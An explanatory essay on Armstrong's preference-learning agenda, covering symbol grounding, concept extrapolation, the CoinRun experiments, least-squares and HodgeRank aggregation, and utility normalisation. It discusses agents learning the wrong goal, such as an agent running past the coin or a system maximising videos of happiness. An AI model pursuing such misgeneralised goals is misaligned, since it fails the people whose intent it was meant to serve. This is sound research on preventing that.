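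Researchers can produce the same failure on purpose. In an experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the researchers selected restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever ambiance came up. For testing, the researchers kept 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. They knew which feature they had planted, whereas an investigator studying Ruth would have to discover which of her correlations matter.

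### Variables that fit by accident

A good fit between an internal variable and an external one can also be meaningless. Armstrong imagines a guard who looks into a greenhouse and forms a belief about whether there is an intruder. The obvious external variable is whether an intruder is there. But an investigator could define a more complicated variable that matches the guard's belief even when a mannequin fools him or an intruder is disguised as a table.

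Someone could even define a variable using a nearby waterfall, setting it to 1 for every state the water was in when the guard believed there was an intruder and to 0 for all other states. This variable "predicts" the guard's belief in every recorded case because its definition contains all the information. The argument is a variant of one by Scott Aaronson. Armstrong calls such cases symbol grounding overfitting. His remedy is to penalise complicated definitions and to require external variables that make sense without reference to the person.

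Penalising complexity is more useful here than in the proof about planners and rewards, where the wrong explanations were about as short as the right one. Here, a list of waterfall states is far longer than "someone is in the greenhouse". But the penalty favours whatever is short in the investigator's vocabulary, so it works only if that vocabulary already contains ordinary human concepts.

Overfitting can also happen inside the head. A superintelligence with access to all of Ruth's sensory signals could calculate the temperature of her room much more accurately than she can. The result is a function of her internal state and predicts the temperature better than any feeling of hers, but it isn't one of her thoughts. An investigator who chose internal variables by how well they fit the world would attribute the machine's calculation to Ruth.

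Armstrong therefore wants to choose internal variables on other grounds. An investigator might look at which parts of Ruth's brain respond when someone asks whether she is hot, and which activity leads her to answer "yes", then check how well that activity predicts the temperature. This can test a proposed pairing, but Armstrong accepts that the test fails if anyone adjusts either variable to improve the fit.

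The hard step is therefore finding the variables to test. A commenter on *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected that starting with variables assumes most of the gap between syntax and semantics has already been bridged. A child learns what a cup is by using one, long before she has a word for it, and her brain may contain nothing as tidy as a variable for "cup".

Artificial networks raise a similar difficulty, even though researchers can record every unit in them. Bushnaq warns in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a network's features need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations, the numbers its units produce. He says researchers often assume that each feature is a single number. If "rich" is spread across Ruth's brain in a more complicated form, a search for one quantity that rises and falls with wealth could find only a correlate of the concept.

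### Natural food and conscious plants

Some concepts have no clear meaning outside the circumstances in which people learned them. Suppose Ruth prefers natural food. Armstrong suggests looking at what usually goes with "natural", such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and extending those concepts to new situations instead, because they make sense in more worlds. Vegetables grown in a tank might be healthier and less polluting than farm vegetables, but they aren't traditional. The procedure could rank the two by how much each connotation matters to Ruth, without deciding whether tank-grown vegetables are natural.

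He adds the example of someone who wants no artificial genetic modification. If breeders produced the same plant by selective breeding, some people would be satisfied. Others object to that kind of optimisation in general and would reject both plants. Both groups state their preference in the same words, so an investigator has to find out what each person means by them, and a meta-preference may help.

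"Good" is better defined than "natural" when applied to people much like those alive today, because kindness, loyalty and consideration tend to go together in them. If it is extended to agents of every kind, it could become a narrow, precise quantity or a broad notion that preserves as many of the old connotations as possible. Armstrong concludes that one should check that a concept has a definite meaning in an agent's environment before accusing the agent of misunderstanding it.

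A conscious plant puts two of Ruth's attitudes in conflict. She readily cuts flowers for a vase, but she would not hurt a conscious creature for decoration. She has never had to choose between these attitudes because she has always taken plants to have no feelings. Giving extreme situations a lower weight limits the damage from a wrong interpretation, but it doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

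### Purple cubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* makes the choice explicit. Its robot puts red cubes in one bin and blue eggs in another, until purple cubes and purple eggs appear on the conveyor belt. A purple cube is closer to a red cube than to a blue egg, but it is neither. Armstrong gives three ways of extending "red cube":

- **Ignore purple objects.** The robot gains nothing by sorting them. This requires a sharp boundary somewhere between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple cube, so two objects that look almost identical can differ in value.
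- **Count them by degree.** If an object is 60% a red cube, the robot gets 60% of the usual reward for sorting it as one.
- **Use the spare bins.** The room has four bins. Purple cubes go in the second and purple eggs in the third, so the bins form a scale from red cube to blue egg.

All three rules give the same result for every object the robot sorted before the purple ones arrived. Armstrong says the choice between them depends on how the machine learning system extrapolates concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences.

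The next object is a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue. It is nearly round, like an egg, but has sharp edges, like a cube. Edges are this robot's strongest connotation after colour, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers, so it treats the icosahedron as closer to a red cube. A robot with different connotations might group it with the eggs, and neither would be wrong.

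The same can happen with people. Two shoppers may agree about every food on the market and still disagree about the first meat grown in a factory, because one associates "natural" mainly with health and the other with tradition. Armstrong's procedure can accommodate this because it builds a separate function for each person. But it requires the strength of each connotation, which may not be clear from the shoppers' past choices.

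The way a concept is extended also affects how cautious the robot should be. Suppose strange objects start to arrive, some floating and some alive, and a button would stop them. A robot that cares only about sorting the familiar objects has no reason to press the button. But pressing it could be worthwhile if the robot also loses utility whenever a red cube leaves the room unsorted, and a strange object might count as partly a red cube.

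### Wei Dai's objection about conscious experience

The agenda suggested that standard machine learning techniques should already be able to turn partial preferences into full rankings of possible universes. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of proposals for value learning, could not see how. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem that standard machine learning could not solve. Since people seem to approach such questions by doing philosophy, he suggested understanding what that involves and then programming or teaching an AI to do it.

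Armstrong replied that the difficulty lies in symbol grounding, especially the web of connotations, rather than in the later step of extending preferences. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet handle it "at all". He was also unsure whether a partial preference has to cover every possible world before the procedure combines it with others. If it doesn't, the procedure could leave some physical systems unranked.

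His reply moves the problem to a different part of the agenda without solving it. The empirical test compares an internal variable with an external one that somebody can identify. Thermometers measure temperature, but with consciousness an investigator can at best check the clear cases, such as a healthy adult who is awake, where behaviour, speech and brain activity all agree. In a simulated brain that talks about its feelings but has no body, these signs would no longer agree, and no measurement determines which of them Ruth's concern should follow.

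Armstrong came close to conceding this in 2026. *Value generalisation theory of change* challenges readers to define "human" or "conscious mind" across all possible futures, down to atoms or quantum fields, and treats the task as hopeless. He still maintains that "prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction, because people know what it means in typical situations and have some intuition about how to extend that meaning. Dai could accept that and still ask how a machine would acquire the intuition.

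### The AI's own concepts

An AI interprets Ruth's symbols using its own concepts, which also need grounding. One commenter pointed out that a capable AI may well have an internal variable for what a person means, but its designers can't construct a training signal that refers to that variable unless they know which one it is or have some other way of pointing to it.

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, offers a partial answer by dropping the idea that symbols must match features of the world itself. "Human being" has no agreed definition in physics, yet people use it without difficulty. He asks instead whether one agent's symbols match another agent's features. Let A be Ruth and B the AI. Then B treats one of Ruth's symbols as perfectly grounded if B has a feature of its own for which, whatever B has observed,

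P_B(Ruth's symbol has value n) = P_B(B's feature has value n)

This is too strict in practice, because it implies that the AI always trusts Ruth's judgement on the matter more than its own. If the symbol is the number of people in a room, the AI should trust her count over its own when only she is in the room, but not when only the AI is. Grounding therefore requires modelling what the other agent knows and what might mislead her, as people routinely do with each other.

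Armstrong illustrates why such a translation could be short. An encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, is useless to an English reader until she finds a brief text in both languages. The brief text is enough because both languages refer to the same world. To turn a book of random symbols into an encyclopaedia, the "translation" would itself have to contain all the encyclopaedia's information. People also share a language, which makes their concepts converge, at least in typical situations. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* also starts from the observation that the same words evoke matching mental content in different people.

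One of Armstrong's own examples shows a danger in this approach. Suppose A feels fear and disgust together only when cold. B may model the pair as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly, even though A has no such feature. But a procedure that used this model to collect A's preferences would record an attitude to the cold, when A has separate attitudes to fear and disgust.

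The designers also can't tell from the translation which of the AI's features is involved. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on that problem directly. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from ARC, describes an attempt to locate a concept inside a model by searching for the reason some of the model's outputs are correlated. The example is a glider, a small moving pattern in a simple simulated world that an observer sees only through sensor readings. ARC expects the same ideas to apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory, but the glider example is far simpler than any human value.

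### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work treats the purple cube as one case of a general problem. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features on which someone based a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new situation. A repainted car is an easy case with one obvious answer. At the other extreme, an AI might replace its whole picture of the world with one that has no concept of a person.

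He told AXRP that extrapolation can succeed, and his favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase did not intend that result. But it counts as a success to people who hold the later value, so an AI cannot use the example to decide which extension to choose before anyone has accepted it.

Armstrong's method is to have the AI produce several candidate goals when it notices that features that used to match no longer do. In one test, pictures of smiling people had the word "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people had "sad". Once the word and the expression no longer match, the AI needs one candidate goal for each. Armstrong admits that people made the choice to use only two candidates. In another task, each image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, either two zeros or two ones. A person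 sees two features, but each curve of each digit would also serve to tell the images apart. Unlabelled images from the new situation help identify the relevant features. If they show a zero above a one, those features are the top digit and the bottom digit.

Armstrong said on the podcast that he strongly believes concept extrapolation can solve part of symbol grounding, though he had not proved it. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos, because that fits the training data perfectly. In his view, the next most natural goal is the happiness of actual people, which fits the data far more easily than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. Designers could then rule out the video goal and adopt the next one. Ruling it out requires a normative assumption, because the video goal fits the data better.

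### The CoinRun experiment

Aligned AI, the Oxford company Armstrong founded with Rebecca Gorman, tested the method on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the game to show how an agent can learn the wrong goal. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When researchers place the coin at random, the trained agent tends to run past it to the end of the level.

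In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent collected most of its coins by accident.

Their own agent used ACE, the company's algorithm for concept extrapolation. It explored 50 of the new levels without any reward information and recorded images of the first 50 time steps in each. From these and the training data, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then compare an image that scored highly on each and choose the correct function. After further training on the chosen function in the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised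 the average of the two functions without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

The improvement is substantial. The prudent agent resembles a procedure that serves both meanings of "rich" when it cannot tell which Ruth intends, and the other agent resembles one that asks her. But the comparison favours ACE because its agent trained in the new levels, while the standard agent first saw them in its test. The better ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. A person also made the decisive judgement, which was easy because everyone already knew that the coin was the point of the game.

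In the experiment, a person chose which goal best accounted for new data, and Armstrong and colleagues left automatic selection to later papers. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, instead described the algorithm as testing for itself which goal fits best. Kahn also reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted an agent to find the right goal the first time it encountered something new. A self-driving car would need to do this to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing.

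Varying the training also helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. This is the easier remedy for CoinRun, but it is hard to apply to human values because nobody can list in advance all the ways familiar features might separate.

Other researchers had already used several hypotheses to classify images and text. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) trains a set of hypotheses that agree on the training data but disagree on new inputs, then selects one using extra information such as a few labels. Armstrong and colleagues believed they were the first to apply such an approach to reinforcement learning. ACE was proprietary in 2023, so outsiders could not easily check their result. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong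 and colleagues, 2025) later presented a method of the same name for cases where features are completely correlated in training and the data don't determine the right generalisation.

These methods need the right hypothesis to be among the candidates. A person choosing between two candidate meanings of "natural" can reject both, but she can't select a third that the system never produced. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examined two methods, including the one by Lee and colleagues, and found that their hypotheses followed the learning algorithm's built-in biases. It also found that using the second-best algorithm instead of the best could reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

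### Language models and missing context

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject under the name "value generalisation". His post *Value generalisation 2* explains why values are harder to extend than empirical concepts. An AI can test an empirical concept against the world and drop it if it is no longer useful. For example, it might find that it predicts events better by tracking atoms than by using the concept "human". Its values would still need something to play the role of "human", and the success of its predictions would not determine what that is.

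He grants that language models are good at discussing concepts once somebody has chosen the relevant ones, but he thinks they are weak at choosing them. As an illustration, he adapted the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In his version, someone defines humans as upright creatures without natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. Claude Fable 5 replied that the fellow was clearly human. Its reply noted the similarity to the old story and even recommended a plucked bird as a better counterexample, but did not mention that the fellow might be a chicken.

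This is a single prompt, and a misleading one, as Armstrong acknowledges. He does not compare the model with people who read the same words, many of whom might also picture a human. A commenter objected that anyone watching the scene would see plenty of evidence that the creature was a chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong answered that systems that describe scenes also fail in new situations, citing the continuing need for human oversight of self-driving cars.

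The model's reply also cannot show whether the model never represented the possibility of a chicken, or represented it and chose the more natural reading. Asking Ruth what she means by "rich" has the same limit. Her answer is evidence about the symbol in her head, but she may never have considered cases where some of its connotations apply and others don't.

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, Armstrong (2026) says he still hopes to solve three parts of the problem: recognising that a situation is new in a way that matters to someone's values, selecting the concepts that apply to it, and extending the values correctly. Even a system that could do only the first would be useful to Ruth, because it could stop and ask her before acting on the wrong meaning of "rich".

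## Fitting many comparisons to one scale

Once an investigator knows what "rich" and "alley" refer to in Ruth's head, he has a large collection of small comparisons, or partial preferences, each with a weight. Armstrong's agenda groups similar ones, extends each group into a ranking of all possible worlds, and fits one utility function to these rankings.

The extension ranks every world, but by only one feature. For example, the ranking based on Ruth's fear of the alley applies to a space colony as well as to her own street, but it is not affected by how rich or generous anyone is in either place.

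Armstrong wants a regularised fit, which accepts small errors on the known comparisons in exchange for a simpler rule that carries over to new ones. Otherwise, a function could match every comparison Ruth has made and still assign arbitrary values to all other worlds. Such a function would be useless to an AI, because she has compared almost none of the worlds the AI might bring about.

### Extending a single preference

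In July 2019, Armstrong defined partial preferences as orderings of worlds and gave a rule for extending one to a numerical score for every world. The worlds a preference ranks usually form chains, such as the same room with zero, one, two or three people smiling. The rule spaces the scores in each chain evenly around zero, two units apart. A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2, and a world the preference does not rank gets 0.

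One reader showed that the result depends on how finely somebody divides the worlds. Suppose D is the best world in a chain of four and Z is the best in a chain of three, so D scores 3 and Z scores 2. If somebody adds two near-copies of the worst world in Z's chain, each differing from it by one atom's position, and ranks them just below it, the chain has five worlds and runs from −4 to 4. Z now scores 4 and overtakes D, although nothing important has changed. Armstrong answered that all steps within one partial preference have equal weight, so the atomic differences would belong to a separate preference with a tiny weight. This works if someone has already decided which steps are equal.

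Another reader imagined a person with two preferences. Among worlds where everyone has food, water and shelter, she prefers those with more social connection. Among worlds where she lives in extreme poverty, she prefers those with a good safety net. No comparison connects the two chains, so each averages 0, and from these two preferences alone, poverty rates as highly on average as comfort. Armstrong answered by adding a third preference, for having one's needs met over living in poverty. He stressed that each extended preference is only one piece of the total utility.

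### Why adding them up fails

His original plan was to extend each partial preference, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), he gave a counterexample to this plan. It has five outcomes and five preferences, each with a weight of 1. Each preference compares two outcomes and assigns +0.5 to the better one, −0.5 to the worse one and 0 to the rest.

| Outcome | A over C | A over B | B over C | B over D | B over E | Total |
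|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| C | −½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |

A and B tie, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. B scores as high as A because it also appears in comparisons with D and E, and A does not. If the person also preferred B to a sixth outcome, F, B would rank above A.

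An investigator could try to fill the gap by asking her to compare A with D. But she might answer by combining "A over B" and "B over D", and the sum would then count those two preferences twice.

Addition also gets the distances wrong. With only "A over B" and "B over C", the gap between A and C is 1. Adding "A over C" increases it to 2, although that ranking already followed from the other two. Armstrong argues that if the gap were larger than 1, the extra comparison should reduce it, because a weight of 1 means the person does not prefer A to C very strongly.

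### Least squares

His replacement starts from what each preference would require by itself. If Ruth prefers H to G with weight w, and no other preference mentions either, then U(H) − U(G) should equal w. When preferences pull in different directions, the procedure looks for the utilities that come closest to meeting all of these requirements. A preference between two outcomes contributes a cost of

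w (Δu − w)²

where Δu is the difference U(H) − U(G). Armstrong calls the total cost the energy and chooses the utility function that minimises it. One can picture each preference as a spring whose natural length and stiffness are both w. If a preference ranks more than two worlds, its cost uses the average squared error over all its pairs, so a long chain does not count for more just because it contains more pairs.

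In the counterexample, set U(B) to 0, U(A) to a and U(C) to −c. The three preferences among A, B and C then cost

(a − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (a + c − 1)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a + c = 2 and a + 2c = 2, so a and c are both 2/3. D and E each appear in only one comparison, so both are exactly −1. A now ranks above B. The gap between A and C is 4/3, which is between the gap of 1 from the direct comparison and the gap of 2 from adding the two separate steps.

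In this formula, the weight sets both the size of the gap and how much missing that gap worsens the fit. Armstrong accepts that these could be separate quantities in other agents, but thinks that in humans a weak preference is generally also one the person is not fussy about.

Under that assumption, the procedure treats settled indifference the same as a missing comparison. Suppose Ruth is certain that she does not care which of two mugs she drinks from. Her preference has a weight of 0, so the procedure can give the mugs very different utilities without penalty. Recording strength and confidence as separate numbers would solve this.

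Comparisons can only fix the utilities of outcomes that they connect, directly or through other outcomes. If Ruth's only preferences were A over C and B over D, nothing would determine whether A is better than B. Armstrong shifts each connected group so that all groups have the same average. When a commenter asked why, Armstrong replied that no information yet distinguishes the groups, and that he also had in mind what happens when someone later adds a utility function that does. Using the same average is a convention, and in his robot example it gives peculiar values to blue eggs on the conveyor belt.

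### Rubes and bleggs

The robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* sorts red cubes and blue eggs, which Armstrong calls "rubes" and "bleggs". A conveyor belt brings them into the room and permanently removes any the robot leaves on it. In each of a thousand time steps, the robot can move one square, pick up an object beside it or put one down. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training, or evolution, has left the robot with many overlapping models instead of one clear goal.

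Three of its partial preferences concern where a single rube ends up, with everything else the same:

- The rube bin is better than the blegg bin, with a weight of 20.
- The rube bin is better than the floor, with a weight of 12.
- The floor is better than the blegg bin, with a weight of 12.

These weights don't fit together. Going from the blegg bin to the rube bin by way of the floor should be worth 24, but the direct comparison makes it worth 20. Set the utility of a rube on the floor to 0. The two floor comparisons have equal weights, so the best fit is symmetrical, with the rube bin at u and the blegg bin at −u. The cost is then

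20(2u − 20)² + 12(u − 12)² + 12(u − 12)²

Its derivative is zero when 80(2u − 20) + 48(u − 12) = 0, which simplifies to 208u = 2176, so u ≈ 10.46.

The robot feels less strongly about bleggs, so the corresponding weights are each 3 lower, at 17, 9 and 9. The cost is 17(2u − 17)² + 18(u − 9)². Its derivative is zero when 172u = 1480, so u ≈ 8.60.

Let V_r score a rube at +1 when it is in its own bin and at −1 when it is in the other one, and let V_b do the same for bleggs. The robot's utility function, before meta-preferences change it, is roughly

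U = 10.46 V_r + 8.60 V_b

For rubes, the comparison of the two bins alone would put u at 10, and either floor comparison alone would put it at 12. The fitted value is closer to 10. The old method of weighted addition would have put the rube bin at 16 and the blegg bin at −16. That gap of 32 is far larger than the gap of 20 or 24 that the robot's own judgements imply.

By these numbers, moving five rubes from the floor to their bin is worth slightly more than doing the same for six bleggs, so a robot short of time should usually move the rubes first.

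### Comparisons that the fit overrules

Least squares repairs Armstrong's counterexample, but it can still reverse a direct comparison, even when a person's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose Ruth prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains with a weight of 1. She prefers the mountains to staying at home with a weight of 10, but prefers the sea to staying at home with a weight of only 1. Her preferences consistently rank the sea first, the mountains second and home last. With home at 0, the formula gives the mountains about 9.5 and the sea about 5.8, so an AI following it would book the mountains.

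The strengths of these preferences are inconsistent, because if the mountains are far better than home, the sea can't be both better than the mountains and barely better than home. People who report strengths unreliably could easily give answers like these. Armstrong's July rule for extending a single preference required that the utilities never reverse its order, but his formula for combining preferences doesn't. Adding that requirement here would raise the sea only to a tie with the mountains, at about 9.2.

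No utility function can match every comparison in a true cycle. Suppose Ruth prefers the cinema to the theatre, the theatre to a concert and a concert to the cinema. If the three comparisons have equal weight, the best fit gives all three evenings the same utility. If their weights are 3, 2 and 1 in that order, the best fit puts the cinema about 1.9 above the theatre and the theatre about 0.4 above the concert. This reverses the weakest comparison, the concert over the cinema, and nearly removes the preference for the theatre over the concert.

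This applies when the cycle runs through several partial preferences. If the cycle is inside a single partial preference, as with the Australian cities, Armstrong's definition makes the worlds in it tied before the fitting starts, so there are no separate weights to use in choosing between them.

Another option is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, known as a Kemeny ranking. In a cycle of three equally strong preferences, this rule would keep two and reverse the third, but it gives no reason to reverse one rather than another. Least squares avoids this arbitrary choice by giving up all three preferences. Finding a Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all large cases.

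### Separating the ranking from the contradictions

Statisticians had already studied nearly the same calculation for ranking films and web pages. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method now known as HodgeRank. It draws each alternative as a point and joins two points if anyone has compared them. Each line carries a number Y_ij, the average strength with which voters prefer j to i, and a weight w_ij, normally the number of voters who made that comparison. The method then finds scores s that minimise

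Σ w_ij (s_j − s_i − Y_ij)²

Jiang and colleagues allow the "voters" to also be the criteria by which someone judges the alternatives, so Ruth's partial preferences could be the voters. If a preference of strength w also gets a weight of w, the formula is Armstrong's cost for simple comparisons. But HodgeRank keeps strength and weight separate, so it can record a confident indifference as a Y of 0 with a large weight.

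It also explains why simple addition failed. When voters have compared every pair and all comparisons count equally, the least-squares score of an alternative is its average margin over the whole set. This is the Borda count from voting theory, and adding up half-points gives the same order. A and B therefore tied because some comparisons were missing. Some will always be missing for a real person, who has compared only a tiny fraction of possible worlds.

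HodgeRank also shows that subtracting the fitted differences from the stated strengths leaves a remainder made up entirely of cycles. For the robot's rubes, the fitted gap between the two bins is 0.92 too large, and each floor gap is 1.54 too small. These errors add up to 4, the difference between 24 and 20. A remainder can exist even when the order contains no cycle, because it also reflects strengths that don't add up.

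Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. One way to express it is as a share of the total weighted sum of squares in the stated strengths. With Armstrong's weights, the examples so far come out as follows:

| Example | Share left in the remainder | Effect on direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's rubes | 0.6% | none reversed |
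| Armstrong's five outcomes | 6.7% | none reversed |
| Ruth's holidays | 4.8% | sea and mountains reversed |
| Ruth's evenings, weights 3, 2 and 1 | 55% | concert and cinema reversed |
| Ruth's evenings, equal weights | 100% | all three become ties |

A large remainder is a clear warning, so an AI that finds more than half of Ruth's stated preferences about evenings there should ask her about them before it buys tickets. A small remainder doesn't certify that the fit is right. In the holiday example, one strong preference accounts for nearly all of the total, so the remainder is small even though the fit gets her favourite holiday wrong. A synthesiser should therefore also check which individual comparisons the result reverses.

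HodgeRank divides the remainder into inconsistencies within triangles of comparisons and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is within triangles, the order of closely ranked options is unreliable but the broad order holds. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second set to the first. Similarly, Ruth might contradict herself about which of three quiet streets is best but consistently prefer all of them to the alley. An AI could then rely on the ranking when choosing between a quiet street and the alley, and leave the choice among the quiet streets to her.

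Longer loops are more troublesome because they can connect alternatives that are far apart in the ranking. In one example in the paper, every triangle is consistent, but the score differences around a loop of six alternatives don't add up to zero. This can happen only if some comparisons are missing. In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues discuss, more than 99% of the ratings were missing, but so many customers had rated films that fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films lacked a comparison. Ruth is one person answering a few short questions, so a much larger share of her pairs will probably lack a comparison, which allows more loops of this kind.

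The remainder shows where comparisons contradict each other, but not why. Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles need not be errors or noise, since even one person can produce them by judging alternatives on several criteria. Ruth might prefer the cinema to the theatre for the price, the theatre to a concert for the conversation afterwards, and a concert to the cinema for the music. Treating the three evenings as equal would lose information about what she likes, but very little would be lost if the cycle came from inattention instead.

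Some recent work on language models keeps the cyclic part instead of discarding it. The usual reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the difference in scores:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j

Here r is an ordinary score, v is a list of numbers that describes a response, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the two responses swap places. The scores represent the ranking, and the last term the cycles. An earlier model used only the last term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, there are cycles for which that model can't also represent a response that beats every member. A model with separate scores can do so by giving that response a high enough r.

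Huang and colleagues' combined model outperformed both simpler ones on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The improvement they highlight, for a version built on the small model Gemma-2B-it, was 1.23%. This is modest evidence that the cyclic part contains something worth keeping. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because they associate cycles with heterogeneous human feedback, and a group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does. Their training method also aims for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, rather than one that maximises a single utility function of the kind Armstrong wants to produce.

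### What the grouping has to settle

Everything so far assumes that the comparisons have already been sorted. The agenda uses machine learning to sort them, and Armstrong wrote that standard techniques should already be able to do this, "with all the usual current problems". Clustering algorithms can group similar items without labels. Alternatively, he suggests taking labels from a person's meta-preferences. If Ruth wants to be free of bias, she has some idea of what a bias is, and the procedure could use that idea to separate her biases from her other preferences.

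Armstrong compares his procedure with a spreadsheet that Jacob Falkovich used to find a life partner. Falkovich divided the goal into subgoals himself, then compared candidates two at a time on each subgoal and built numerical rankings from the results. Armstrong's procedure also builds numbers from pairwise comparisons, but the machine has to discover the subgoals.

Some mistakes in grouping do little harm under least squares. Suppose the robot's preference for the rube bin over the blegg bin appears twice because the system failed to recognise two phrasings of the same question. Under simple addition, the gap between the bins would grow from 32 to 52. Under least squares, it falls slightly, from 20.9 to 20.5, because the duplicate only pulls the fit closer to a number already in the data. The method is therefore fairly tolerant of composite preferences accidentally included in the data.

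Other mistakes change the answer much more. Suppose Ruth has two reasons to prefer the main road to the alley. It is safer, with a weight of 6, and it takes her past a bakery, with a weight of 2. If the system records these as separate features, each compared with the other held fixed, the fit gives the main road an advantage of 8. If it records them as two judgements about the same pair, "main road over alley", the fit treats them as two measurements of one quantity and gives an advantage of 5, so adding the bakery as a reason lowers the advantage from the 6 that safety alone would give.

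So the system must determine whether two judgements express the same preference in different words or give different reasons for the same choice. It should average them in the first case and add them in the second. A present-day language model could easily sort Ruth's statements by topic, but that would not show which case applies. "I'd feel safer on the main road" and "the alley frightens me" could be one preference, or they could be a concern about crime and a separate wish not to feel afraid. The difference would matter to Ruth if an AI offered her a pill that removed her fear but not the risk of being mugged.

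The toy model does not test any of this. Armstrong put the robot's varied phrasings into the example and then assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise the differences as noise. He made the same assumption about floor tiles. For any two tiles, the robot prefers one to the other with a weight of 0.001, and the algorithm is supposed to recognise that one tile is as good as another. He said this part of the example would gain most from a real machine learning agent, but that he had been unable to find a suitable one.

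Armstrong conceded to Wei Dai that standard machine learning could not yet handle the symbol grounding. This limit also applies to the grouping, because the agenda groups preferences by their webs of connotations. His claim about standard techniques is plausible for a system that already has information about which features Ruth's judgements refer to and which of those features she is holding fixed. Without that information, an algorithm can still produce tidy clusters and a precise utility function, but it may average reasons that it should add.

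## Normalisation: making strengths of preference comparable

The main road's advantage of 8 is the sum of 6 for safety and 2 for the bakery, which makes sense only if both numbers are in the same unit. If Ruth had rated safety out of 10 and bakeries out of 100, adding the two ratings would be as meaningless as adding six metres to two feet and getting eight.

Utility functions always have this problem because their scales are arbitrary. Suppose Ruth's wish for riches assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to three worlds, A, B and C, and her wish to be generous assigns them 0, 1 and 2. Each world then has a total of 2. If an investigator multiplies the second function by ten, it still represents the same wish, but the totals become 2, 11 and 20, and C is best. If he divides it by ten instead, A is best.

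Economists face the same problem when they compare the utilities of different people, and philosophers face it when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by how well off people are on average, and total utilitarianism by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If a person weights each theory's numbers by her confidence in it, total utilitarianism will settle nearly every choice about large populations, even if she thinks it is probably false, because its numbers grow with the population. Armstrong worked on this with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill before he wrote the agenda. He reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found no rule clearly better than the others in every way.

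### Four ways to choose a unit

Each rule divides a utility function u by a number k(u), its unit, and then adds the results by weight:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x) / k(uᵢ)

| Rule | Unit k(u) |
|---|---|
| Equal range (min-max) | max u − min u |
| Mean-max | max u − mean u |
| Equal variance | √(mean of (u − mean u)²) |
| Willingness to pay | u(P) − u(Q), where Q is a fallback and P is a better way of settling the outcome |

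In Armstrong's posts, u gives the expected utility of each policy an agent could follow. The examples here assume that each policy leads to one world for certain.

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes a family of rules whose unit is the amount of utility someone would give up to move from Q to P. If P is her own control and Q is control by an enemy who wants the worst for her, the unit is the range of her utility function. If Q is instead a random choice, the unit is that of mean-max. If Q is a default outcome, the unit is that of an existing bargaining method, the mutual worth solution. Another rule, mean difference, uses the average utility she would give up to move from the worse to the better of two randomly chosen outcomes. Equal variance does not fit the scheme because it squares the differences.

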